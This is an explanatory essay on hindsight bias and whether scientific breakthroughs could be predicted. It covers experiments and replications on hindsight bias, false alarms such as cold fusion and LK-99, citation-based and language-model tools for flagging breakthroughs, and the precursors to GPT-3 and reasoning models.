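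In one of Fischhoff's 24 comparisons, students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The reported outcome seemed likelier in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description included the line that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Noddack's sentence, a side remark in 1934, came to seem important in the same way once people knew that uranium splits.

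In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, but knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how others who did not know the result had answered, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses for it by 8.7 points. Judging what an insider should have expected in 1934 is much the same task. Patent judges also face it when they must decide whether an invention was obvious without letting their knowledge of it guide them.

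People misremember their own forecasts too. Fischhoff and a colleague asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, the students overstated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. This is a reason to be careful with recollections such as Wheeler's, that he and Katharine Way might have thought of fission.

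Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found a similar effect with scientific results. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) describe the design in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*. Everyone read how a study worked, and some people also read what it had found. Those who knew the finding rated it as less surprising, and more likely to recur if someone repeated the study, than those who considered it only as a possibility.

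### How well do the experiments hold up?

*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) reports close replications of Fischhoff's second experiment and of the one on scientific results. Hindsight bias averaged 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people asked to ignore the outcome. Among the 608 people who judged scientific results, it was 0.40, according to FORRT's entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises* in a catalogue of replications. An effect of 0.40 means the average person who knew a result found it more predictable than did about two-thirds of the people who didn't know it.

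FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two other attempts to repeat the 1975 work, both of which failed. The 2025 study was preregistered (the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data) and found no difference among 431 people in Brazil. The 2024 study may describe the same data, since both examined depressive symptoms and reported the result in nearly the same words.

Munnich and colleagues also preregistered their tests, in which 112 online workers and 166 students judged four published psychology studies. Knowing the results made little consistent difference to their judgments. But everyone had to explain how the opposite result could have arisen before judging the real one, and the researchers suspect that this removed the bias. The people who did not know the result had also just explained why it might happen, which may have made it seem more likely. The tests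 are therefore weak evidence against hindsight bias about research.

Two reviews pooled the older studies and found an effect of about the same size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the effect small. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 27% of people, and in some situations would change no one's. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. The effect was larger for trivia questions than for real events.

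If knowing an outcome doubles its odds, a reader who now feels that a breakthrough had a 40% chance should lower that to about 25%. This rough correction is worth making, but doubling the odds would not make a hopeless idea seem likely.

A correction based on Fischhoff's experiments may be too small for famous discoveries. His student participants spent about half an hour on a short text, while a historian may spend years on one case and end up with a coherent story. Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight Bias* that the bias is greater when the story is better. Surprising outcomes can also increase it, but only once people have found an explanation that removes the surprise. Meitner and Frisch's picture of a nucleus as a dividing drop is such an explanation.

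### Explaining the opposite result

The best-supported way to reduce hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which doctors read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less of the bias, though some remained. Slovic and Fischhoff found that the bias also shrank, but did not vanish, when people explained how a study could have had the opposite result.

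Listing two or three alternative outcomes works best for reducing hindsight bias. People who try to list ten find it hard, and they take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not show smaller effects, possibly because some methods are useless and dilute the benefit of the others. Fischhoff wrote in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* that merely warning people about the bias has little effect. Expertise does not reliably protect against it either. The 1991 review found less bias among experts, but the 2004 review, which used a stricter definition of expertise, found no such link.

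A different outcome is easy to imagine for some of the five cases. Roslin's 277 eggs could have produced no lamb, and tightly packed DNA could have stopped Cas9 from working in human cells. For PCR, however, the most plausible alternative is that someone would have invented it several years earlier.

Fischhoff also recommended going back to documents from the time. Solter's commentary of March 1996 and AlQuraishi's essay of December 2018 show what two insiders thought before they knew the outcome, so they are better evidence than their later memories would be. Recording a prediction at least lets other people check it, but may not change how predictable the result feels to the person who made it. The University of Portsmouth's *Preregistration and hindsight bias* summarises a project that found no link between preregistration and researchers' hindsight bias about their own results. Rubin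 quotes the team's conclusion that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is.

### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described the problem before Fischhoff measured it. In her 1962 book, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, she asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States when American intelligence had collected so many signs of it. She called these signs "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading information around them "noise". Some reports pointed towards Southeast Asia, which Japan attacked at almost the same time, and others towards the Soviet Union, which it did not attack.

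In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, Roberta Wohlstetter wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Fischhoff quoted the passage and later said in *Hindsight bias* that her book had strongly influenced his experiments.

The early literature on uranium contained many competing conjectures, and the Berlin chemists followed up a mistaken objection to Fermi's element 93 instead of Noddack's. Judging how much Noddack's suggestion stood out at the time requires counting the other conjectures that looked equally good, and historians rarely do this.

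Fischhoff pointed out a general version of this mistake. People who want to know whether two things go together look mainly at the cases where both happened. Someone who wants to know whether signs predict breakthroughs needs all four combinations:

| | Breakthrough | No breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign beforehand** | Fission, Dolly, PCR, CRISPR, AlphaFold | False alarms |
| **Little or no sign** | Complete surprises | Most research |

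### Promising papers that led nowhere

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) selected papers for what they promised rather than for their later success. They found 101 articles, published from 1979 to 1983 in six major journals, that clearly claimed their findings could lead to a new way of treating or preventing disease. They then checked what had come of those claims by October 2002.

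| Result by October 2002 | Number of the 101 findings |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Used extensively for the licensed purpose | 1 |

About one promise in 20 led to a licensed treatment within roughly two decades, and one in 100 to a widely used one. These rates are uncertain because the numbers are small. With five licensed treatments from 101 promises, the underlying licensing rate could be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

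The count is also a harsh test of the science, because a correct finding can still fail as a treatment if it is unsafe, too expensive or no better than an existing drug. The study had no comparison group of papers without such promises, so we can't tell from it how much a promise raised the odds of a licensed treatment. If only one ordinary paper in 1,000 led to one, a promise would be a valuable sign even though 95% of promises failed.

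The study did find some signs that distinguished the better prospects. Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom led to one later. Papers with at least one author from industry reached human trials about eight times as fast (plausible range 3 to 19 times). Companies may have chosen better ideas or pushed their own harder, but either way an outsider could have seen the authors' affiliations on the day of publication.

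A time limit like that can fail in an individual case. Someone who gave up on Kleppe's 1971 plan after 12 years would have given up in 1983, the year Mullis thought of PCR.

### Cold fusion and LK-99

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a table-top glass cell. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Ordinary deuterium fusion releases nearly a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat, enough to endanger anyone nearby. The two chemists reported only a tiny fraction of that many neutrons.

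Several laboratories announced supporting results within weeks, but Georgia Tech quickly withdrew its own because its neutron detector had been reacting to heat. More careful groups, including one at Caltech, found no fusion. In November a panel advising the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not persuasive.

The claim about LK-99 did not last as long. In July 2023 a team from Seoul posted papers claiming that this compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance and expel magnetic fields, and every confirmed one needs extreme cold or enormous pressure. The team reported a sharp drop in resistance near 104 °C and showed a fragment partly floating above a magnet.

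Laboratories around the world soon made their own samples. By mid-August they had traced the drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide, and the floating to ordinary magnetism. A group in Germany made pure crystals of the compound and found that they were insulators.

An insider could not have dismissed these claims just because they contradicted accepted theory, since fission had too. Reputation was no better a guide. Fleischmann was a distinguished electrochemist, and some of the best radiochemists in Europe had been wrong about element 93. The speed of confirmation is a useful but imperfect guide. Others repeated the fission experiments within weeks, but no one repeated the cloning of Dolly for more than a year, and until then she could have been another case like Illmensee's cloned mice.

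A better check was to ask what else should happen if the claim were true. If uranium splits, its fragments should produce large pulses in an ionisation chamber, and Frisch saw them within days of looking. If deuterium fuses in the usual way, it should produce neutrons. If a material superconducts, its resistance should fall to zero and it should expel magnetic fields, and nobody showed this convincingly for LK-99. An insider could make all these checks without knowing whether the claim would hold up.

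Both false alarms also differed from most of the earlier precursors in claiming the whole breakthrough at once. Fermi's surplus half-lives, the lambs cloned from embryo cells and the better protein contacts of 2016 were modest results that later turned out to matter. Nobody keeps a list of the most comparable false alarms, which would be modest results that led nowhere.

### Discoveries with little warning

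In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was sending electrical discharges through a glass tube in Würzburg when he noticed a fluorescent screen glowing nearby, although black card covered the tube. By the end of December he had described rays that passed through flesh and showed the bones. Physicists had studied such tubes for decades but had published no reason to expect these rays.

People found precursors to the discovery of X-rays as soon as they knew what to look for. In 1890 Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings in Philadelphia had accidentally made an X-ray photograph of some coins, but they did not recognise it until 1896. William Crookes, a British pioneer of discharge tubes, is said to have returned fogged photographic plates to their maker as faulty. Philipp Lenard had published experiments with rays that left a tube through a thin metal window, and his equipment probably produced X-rays.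 Of these precursors, only Lenard's work was available to readers beforehand, and he did not report a new kind of ray in it.

High-temperature superconductivity at first seems an equally complete surprise. Between 1911 and 1973, the highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct rose from 4 to 23 kelvins (K), or degrees above absolute zero. Then it stopped rising, and many physicists thought the limit was near 30 K. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's laboratory near Zurich reported signs of superconductivity at around 30 K in a copper oxide. Groups in Tokyo and Houston confirmed the discovery by the end of the year, and early in 1987 a related material superconducted at 93 K.

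Specialists had more clues to high-temperature superconductivity than they had to X-rays. Researchers had known of superconducting oxides since the 1960s, and by the mid-1970s they knew of two families that superconducted at about 13 K. In 1985 Bernard Raveau's group in France described a closely related copper oxide that conducted like a metal, but did not cool it far enough to find superconductivity. Bednorz read that paper and tried similar materials. The literature therefore gave researchers a reason to test copper oxides, but no good reason to expect superconductivity at 93 K.

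If even X-rays had precursors, finding one afterwards tells us very little about whether a discovery was predictable. A precursor counts as a warning only if it was in print and gave a specialist reason to change a forecast. Raveau's paper qualifies because it gave readers a reason to test copper oxides, whereas Lenard's published experiments gave nobody a reason to expect X-rays.

### Jumps in technological trends

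AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in many areas of technology to help judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). For each measure, such as the size of ships, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each jump represented. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

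For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.3 K a year from 1911 to 1973. At that rate, going from 23 K to 93 K would have taken about 230 years. This calculation is simplified, but Discover magazine reported that the project's early list of large jumps included high-temperature superconductors. The list also included nuclear weapons, which represented about 6,000 years of progress.

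In the final counts of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, 20 of 38 trends had at least one jump of 10 years or more, and 15 had a large one, of more than 100 years. In total, 63 separate events caused 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Many of the jumps depended on how one drew the earlier trend. Only ten events caused a large jump that was also a clear break with the past, and Grace adds five that caused clear breaks of between 10 and 100 years.

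The researchers mostly chose trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts (2015) suggests treating the results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies. It also warns that the results probably contain many minor errors. The survey measured breaks in trends, not how surprised people were. A giant ship can be a large jump on a graph of tonnage even though anyone could have watched its construction for years. The survey therefore shows that large, clear jumps occur, but it does not show how many came without warning.

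### When a weak sign is worth acting on

Nobody has real figures for all four combinations (sign or no sign, breakthrough or no breakthrough), so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose 10 of 1,000 promising lines of research will become breakthroughs, and a sign appears in 80% of those 10 and 10% of the other 990.

| | Breakthrough | No breakthrough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 8 | 99 | 107 |
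| **No sign** | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A line of research with the sign has an 8 in 107 chance of success, or about 7.5%. The same calculation applies to prediction software, whatever its error rates.

Hindsight bias can make the 80% figure for breakthroughs too high, because people who know the outcome can find a sign in almost anything. If the sign had really appeared before only 40% of the breakthroughs, the chance that a breakthrough follows the sign would fall to 3.9%. Missing records of failures can make the 10% figure for failures too low. If the sign had appeared in 30% of the failures and the 80% figure were correct, the chance would be 2.6%.

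The sign is still useful for deciding where to look. Lines without it succeed only 0.2% of the time. Testing all 1,000 lines would take 100 tests per breakthrough found. Testing only those with the sign would take about 13 per breakthrough, but would miss two of the ten breakthroughs. If a conclusive test costs $100,000, testing every line with the sign is worthwhile if finding a breakthrough early is worth more than about $1.3 million.

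Even an imperfect test can help a great deal. Suppose it passes 90% of the real breakthroughs and 5% of the others. Of the 107 lines with the sign, about seven real breakthroughs and five false alarms would pass, so a line that passed would have a 59% chance of success. This works only if the test produces new evidence, so asking a second expert to read the same paper would add much less.

Watching can take even less effort, since it may only mean reading a group's next paper or asking whether anyone has repeated its result. Noddack's suggestion was worth testing even if it was very unlikely to be right, because the test would have needed only a little uranium, a neutron source and an ionisation chamber without the foil in 1935.

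## Can software pick out breakthroughs from the literature in advance?

Software can scan every abstract in a field, so it could follow up signs that are too weak to be worth a specialist's time. Researchers have tried to use it both to spot important papers within two or three years of publication and to flag topics before their breakthroughs happen. Only advance flagging could have warned anyone about fission or PCR, and it is much harder to test.

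### How to score a detector

Precision is the share of flagged items that turn out to be breakthroughs. Recall is the share of all breakthroughs that the software flagged. High recall is easy to get on its own, since software that flags everything misses nothing. Researchers therefore often combine the two into a single score, F1, which is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

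Precision, and therefore F1, depends heavily on how rare breakthroughs are in the test. A detector based on the sign in the earlier example would flag 80% of breakthroughs and 10% of everything else, so its precision would fall as breakthroughs became rarer.

| | Balanced test | Realistic mix |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs and others | 100 and 100 | 10 and 990 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | 10 | 99 |
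| Precision | 89% | 7.5% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.14 |

The detector is the same in both columns. Researchers often use balanced samples because they have few successes to learn from, but a detector with a good F1 on such a sample may produce mostly false alarms in real use.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead too. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) built a model to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would cite a paper. It was right 84% of the time, according to ACT-IAC, but its F1 score, which is lowered by both false alarms and missed papers, was only 0.56.

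### Spotting an important paper early

In 1947 a theorist worked out the properties of a single layer of carbon atoms, now called graphene. Nobody had a free-standing sheet to test until 2004, when Konstantin Novoselov, Andre Geim and their colleagues reported how to make one. Their paper was among the most cited on graphene from the start, and many citations came from researchers new to the subject.

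Winnink, Tijssen and van Raan, in *Searching for new breakthroughs in science*, turned patterns from graphene and three other case studies into five search algorithms. Each looks at who cites a paper in its first 24 to 36 months:

- One looks for a rapid inflow of new researchers. It requires at least 52 new first authors between the end of the first year and the end of the third, a threshold taken from the graphene paper.
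- Another counts how many disciplines the citing papers come from.
- A third looks for papers that draw on basic science but that mostly applied researchers cite.
- A fourth looks for discoveries that only the discoverers' own circle has taken up so far.
- The last looks for a small knot of papers that cite one another unusually often.

Winnink and colleagues started with 2.7 million papers published from 1990 to 1994 and kept the 10% in each discipline with the most early citations. The algorithms then flagged 4,946 papers under one way of dividing science into disciplines, and 15,074 under another. They flagged at least one key paper behind each of five of the eight Nobel Prizes that rested on work from those years, and all 11 eligible papers on *Nature*'s list of the 100 most cited papers ever.

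Catching five of eight prizes is impressive, because the two searches together flagged fewer than 1% of the papers. But someone would still have to pick the few great discoveries out of thousands of flagged papers, and Winnink and colleagues accept that this needs expert judgement. The list of most-cited papers is also an easy test, because it involves predicting later citations from early ones.

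The method ignores sleeping beauties, papers that go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited, by design. It could also mistake a sensation for a discovery, and Winnink and colleagues give the 1989 cold fusion paper as an example. Retractions often come too late to help, because they take 26 to 47 months on average, depending on the reason for the retraction.

Other researchers look at how the citing papers are connected as well as how many there are. In 2021 Chao Min and colleagues measured how closely the papers citing a discovery are linked, and reported that breakthroughs differ from ordinary papers early on. Yu, Liang and Xie argued in *Predicting Scientific Breakthroughs Based on Structural Dynamic of Citation Cascades* (2024) that such predictions still needed substantial improvement because earlier methods ignored how the citation network changes over time.

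Physics World's *Have you published a disruptive paper?* (2026) describes a newer tool, which its developers tested on 55 million papers. The tool compares the research a paper built on with the research that paper later inspired. R&D World reports that it works better than older measures when two groups make the same discovery. Like the citation algorithms, it needs later papers.

All these methods start counting when a discovery appears in print. A two-year window starting with the June 2012 test-tube result for Cas9 would have ended in June 2014, well over a year after the first papers on using it to edit human cells.

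### How the NIH system flags topics

Software must decide which papers belong to a topic before it can flag that topic. One way is co-citation, which links two papers whenever a third paper cites both. Suppose four new papers each cite A and B, and a fifth cites B and C. The link between A and B has a strength of 4, and the link between B and C has a strength of 1, even if A, B and C never cite each other. Software that groups strongly linked papers would put A and B in one topic and C in another. If more papers later cite B and C together, the two topics may merge.

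Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, describe a system that NIH's Office of Portfolio Analysis built on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. The software groups about 17 million biomedical papers into roughly 50,000 topics by co-citation.
2. It repeats the grouping for each year from 1981 to 2017, leaving out all later papers, and traces how topics grow, split and merge.
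3. The team chose 21 topics that had won a major award, such as a Nobel Prize or a Lasker Award for medical research, and looked for what they had in common beforehand.
4. A statistical model then flags other topics with the same pattern.

Before a breakthrough, a fast-changing topic produces a burst of papers, and many of the papers quickly become influential. Townson (2026), in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?*, reports that the best single indicator was the share of a topic's papers that were new since the year before. Topics on their way to a breakthrough also merged with other topics more often. Journal reputation was a poor guide, since 135 ordinary topics appeared, on average, in more highly cited journals than the breakthrough topics did.

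Kris Willis, a former NIH official who worked on the system, thinks it detects researchers changing direction to work on advances they find promising. In *Making Our Own Luck*, Willis says it gives an average of five years' warning before a discovery, while Davis and colleagues report a maximum of twelve.

As a test, the team looked for every topic that showed the pattern from 1994 to 1997. It found 18, and Willis says 17 of them led to a breakthrough. These include a type of light microscopy that shows unusually fine detail, the sequencing of the human genome, and directed evolution, which improves enzymes through rounds of mutation and selection.

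The false alarm was a group of painkillers that included Vioxx and Celebrex. They looked like a triumph until researchers linked Vioxx to serious heart problems. Its maker withdrew it five years after approval. Willis points out that anyone relying on expert opinion at the time would have made the same mistake.

### Was it 17 out of 18?

Seventeen out of 18 is a precision of 94%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 73%, even if the team classified every topic correctly. Recall is harder to judge, because nobody has a complete list of breakthroughs. Willis accepts that the system may miss some.

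A bigger problem is that the team built the model from topics with major awards but used a looser standard for breakthroughs in the test. One of the 17 is a less invasive operation for a swollen aorta, for which a surgeon received a professional society's award. Another is a set of questionnaires on the quality of life of people with HIV, and Willis and her colleagues could find no significant recognition for the people who developed them. Both advances helped patients, but almost any busy medical topic will produce something useful within 20 years. The team also knew that the software had flagged the topics they were judging. In a stronger test, outsiders would judge a mix of flagged and unflagged topics without knowing which were which.

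The timing of the breakthrough also matters. Willis's main example is leptin, a hormone that limits appetite. Jeffrey Friedman's group identified its gene in 1994, and three papers in 1995 showed what the hormone did. The software's signal appeared in the data for 1996, which was 14 years before Friedman shared a Lasker Award for the work but at least a year after the discovery. Similarly, the public project to sequence the human genome began in 1990 and was already well known by the mid-1990s. In such cases the system recognised an important advance early, which is easier than predicting one.

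NIH now runs the software on more than 35 million publications and says it detects topics likely to produce a breakthrough within two to twelve years. The examples in NIH's *Historical Predicted Breakthroughs* include mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, which engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. NIH reconstructed these predictions for topics that had already succeeded, so its current predictions will be a better test.

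Willis proposes a funding experiment that would also test the software's predictions. Funders would take the roughly 30 topics that the software flags from 2018 to 2023, give half of them strong support for a decade, at about $300 million a year, and compare the two halves after five and ten years. The experiment is meant to find out whether extra money helps, but the half without it would also show how often flagged topics succeed on their own, especially if the funders added some unflagged topics for comparison.

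### Forecasting approved drugs

Drug approvals are a clearer target, because a regulator decides what counts. Arabi and Hutchins (2026), in *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, also divided the medical literature into topics year by year. They counted a topic as a success if it later contained a paper on a decisive trial of a drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved. Their sample covered 99 drugs approved from 2012 to 2017.

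The topics that succeeded had many recent papers and a high share of clinical work. They also had an unusually high share of reviews and editorials, perhaps because people write these when a subject is attracting attention. The model flagged the topics of about 80% of the drugs before approval, and of about 65% at least eight years before. Among the 29 drugs for which the researchers could find the start date of an important mid-stage trial, the model flagged the topic before the trial began 86% of the time.

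The reported F1 of 0.84 comes from a balanced sample. The imaginary detector in the table has the same F1, and most of its flags were false alarms once successes were rare. The model was also trained on examples from the 99 drugs, so ten best-selling drugs from outside the sample are a fairer test. The model flagged eight of those ten before approval, but best-sellers probably come from unusually busy fields, which would make them easier to find.

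The most revealing test used 21 drugs that had looked promising and then failed in trials. The model had flagged the topics of 13 of them (62%), compared with 82% for the approved drugs. Arabi and Hutchins report that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.55), but that p-value appears to be a mistake, because the same test on their counts gives about 0.08. So the model may be slightly better at separating successes from failures than they suggest, but it still flagged most of the failures.

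Arabi and Hutchins conclude that the model predicts which diseases will get a new treatment rather than which drug will work. For example, the cancer drug iniparib failed, while others they place in the same class succeeded. Predictions about diseases are still useful to a funder. The model also does more than pick out popular diseases, since other topics on the same disease scored much lower.

Unlike most work in this area, the study includes real forecasts. Arabi and Hutchins list 43 topics, out of tens of thousands, that scored highly in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Since the model's signal most often came ten years before approval, nobody will be able to judge the list properly until the mid-2030s.

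### Combinations that nobody has tried

Citation methods can only flag research that people have already done. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) describes an attempt to assess pairs of ideas before anyone has combined them. Gu and Krenn extracted about 38,000 concepts in optics and quantum physics from paper titles and abstracts, and linked two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both. They then trained a neural network to predict which unlinked pairs would collect many citations within three years.

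They trained the network on what happened from 2016 to 2019, then tested its predictions for 2019 to 2022. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and the network scored above 0.9 in most tests.

Much of that score came from predicting which pairs anyone would study at all, since a pair that nobody writes about gets no citations. When Gu and Krenn tested the network only on pairs that researchers later combined, its AUC for separating the highly cited from the barely cited fell to about 0.67. The pair it ranked highest for the years after 2022 was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

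Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues had tested a related idea on materials in 2019. They used software to place the words from 3.3 million abstracts in a mathematical space, with words from similar contexts close together. They then looked for materials that were close to the word "thermoelectric", which means able to turn heat into electricity, but that no abstract had described that way. To test the method, they repeated it using only abstracts from before a chosen year. A material among the top 50 suggestions was about eight times as likely as a random material to be studied as a thermoelectric within the next five years.

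This method doesn't need citations, so it could in principle connect literatures that don't cite each other, as Swanson did by hand. But the test mostly measured how well it predicted what researchers would study next, and a material can be studied and still be a poor thermoelectric.

### Language models and leakage

Language models can predict both what people will study and what an experiment will find. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, a test that pairs a real neuroscience abstract with a copy in which they had changed the results. Language models picked the real abstract 81% of the time on average, while human experts picked it 63% of the time.

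In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues ran a similar test on AI research. They gave a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had worked better in experiments. It was right 77% of the time. On a set of ideas about language processing it scored 64%, against 49% for experts, who did no better than guessing. Newer models have overtaken the ones in both tests, so today's AI would probably score higher.

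Choosing between two results is much easier than finding a breakthrough, however, because someone else has already chosen the question and narrowed the answer to two possibilities. In 1934, nobody had narrowed the possibilities to nuclear fission and one alternative.

Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory in Seattle, built a broader test called PreScience with the University of Chicago. Given the scientific record up to a fixed date, a system must predict which researchers will work together, which earlier papers they will build on, what they will contribute and how influential that contribution will be. When the team chained these steps together to simulate 12 months of AI research, the simulated papers were less diverse than the real ones. This is a problem for forecasting breakthroughs, which tend to be unusual papers.

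All such tests have to prevent leakage of information from after the forecast date into the forecast. A current language model was trained on thousands of accounts of fission, so a correct forecast from the physics journals of 1938 would not show that the journals alone were enough to predict it. Telling the model to ignore later events may not help much, since Fischhoff's students could not fully ignore an outcome either.

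One remedy is to test the model only on results that came out after its training data ended, as Wen and colleagues did, but this works only for recent surprises. The other is to train a model only on text from before the surprise. That was easy for Tshitoyan's fairly small system, but a large language model needs far more text, and much less is available from the 1930s than from today.

Knowledge of later events can leak into citation systems in a subtler way. The NIH team gave its software only the papers available in each past year, but trained it on breakthroughs the team had picked with hindsight. A stricter test of a 1996 forecast would train the model only on breakthroughs recognised by 1996.

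### Would software have flagged the five cases?

A system like NIH's would probably have done best on CRISPR. After 2007 the number of papers grew quickly, many of them became influential, and researchers arrived from other fields. The software might well have flagged the topic before 2012, but as research on how bacteria resist viruses. A reader would still have had to recognize that it mattered for editing human genes.

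It might also have flagged research on predicting contacts in proteins, which expanded after 2011. But CASP's public scores already gave a better forecast.

Dolly the sheep would have been harder for software to predict. Commercial interest in cloning livestock had faded by the 1990s, and the most important precursor paper appeared only four months before her birth, which left almost no time for citations to build up.

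For fission, software might have detected that laboratories in Rome, Berlin and Paris were working on irradiated uranium. But it would have labelled the topic with the researchers' own words, which were about new elements beyond uranium. Noddack's paper would not have corrected that label, because citation methods give little weight to a paper that hardly anyone cites.

Citation software would almost certainly have missed PCR. Khorana's group had moved on by 1974 and hardly anyone else was interested, so there was no growth in the topic to detect. A language model could have found Kleppe's paragraph without relying on citations, but it would also have found many other untested proposals. A search limited to methods that their inventors had tried and abandoned might have worked better.

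## Were recent jumps in AI visible in papers beforehand?

Forecasters have been recording dates and probabilities for AI progress for years, whereas no comparable record exists for fission or PCR. Three recent jumps in AI capability can therefore be checked against what forecasters expected beforehand: GPT-3 in 2020, reasoning models in 2024 and 2025, and the wave of mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026.

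All three jumps had precursors in print, but some were more informative than others. A published method suggests how something might work, and a published result shows it working on a smaller or easier problem, but only a dated forecast predicts when it will happen.

### GPT-3

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Surprisingly, it could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Given some example sums, it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit sums right.

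OpenAI had published the basic method in February 2019 with GPT-2, a similar model that had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 could answer some questions about a passage and translate a little without special training for either task, and larger versions did better. But it answered only about 4% of a standard set of factual questions correctly, so a reader could reasonably have seen it as just a curiosity.

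Studies of scale gave a better reason to expect further progress. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that errors in translation, speech recognition and other tasks fell along smooth curves as training data grew. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found similar curves for language models as their size and the computing power used to train them grew. A specialist could use these curves to estimate how well a model a hundred times the size of GPT-2 would predict text, but nobody had published a way to work out whether such a model could add numbers.

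No one seems to have made a dated forecast of anything like GPT-3. The closest is a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. The researchers' median estimate for writing a good high-school essay was 2026, and OpenAI's models could do it by about 2023.

The doubts were reasonable because GPT-2 wrote fluently but made elementary mistakes. In the same month as Kaplan's paper, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that GPT-2 did not understand what it wrote and that researchers should try other approaches.

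Many specialists were unprepared for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper came out. In interviews reposted in *Mo Putera's Shortform*, Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems his colleagues were working on "just disappeared" in a day. The interviews rely on memory, but hindsight bias would have led people to understate their surprise.

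### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. It solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI published the scores but kept most of the method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and explained how it had trained the model.

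Much of the method had been accumulating in print for three years:

- In October 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of many attempted solutions. This helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger.
- In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models did better on many problems if their prompts included worked solutions with every step written out.
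- In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR. A model wrote out its reasoning, the researchers kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and the model trained on those before trying again.
- In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a verifier on 800,000 human judgements of single steps, and used it to solve 78% of a sample of competition problems.
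- In August 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues reported that, on problems a small model could sometimes solve, extra computation while answering could beat a model 14 times larger.

DeepSeek's own method was simpler than most of these. The company gave a model problems with checkable answers and used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right. One version trained this way improved from 16% to 71% on the same exam.

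DeepSeek had also tried grading each step and reported that the benefit did not justify the effort. Someone who read *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023 and expected reasoning models to depend on step-by-step grading would have been right about the goal but possibly wrong about the method. The biologist who guessed that CRISPR would become a tool but followed the research on Cas3 was in a similar position.

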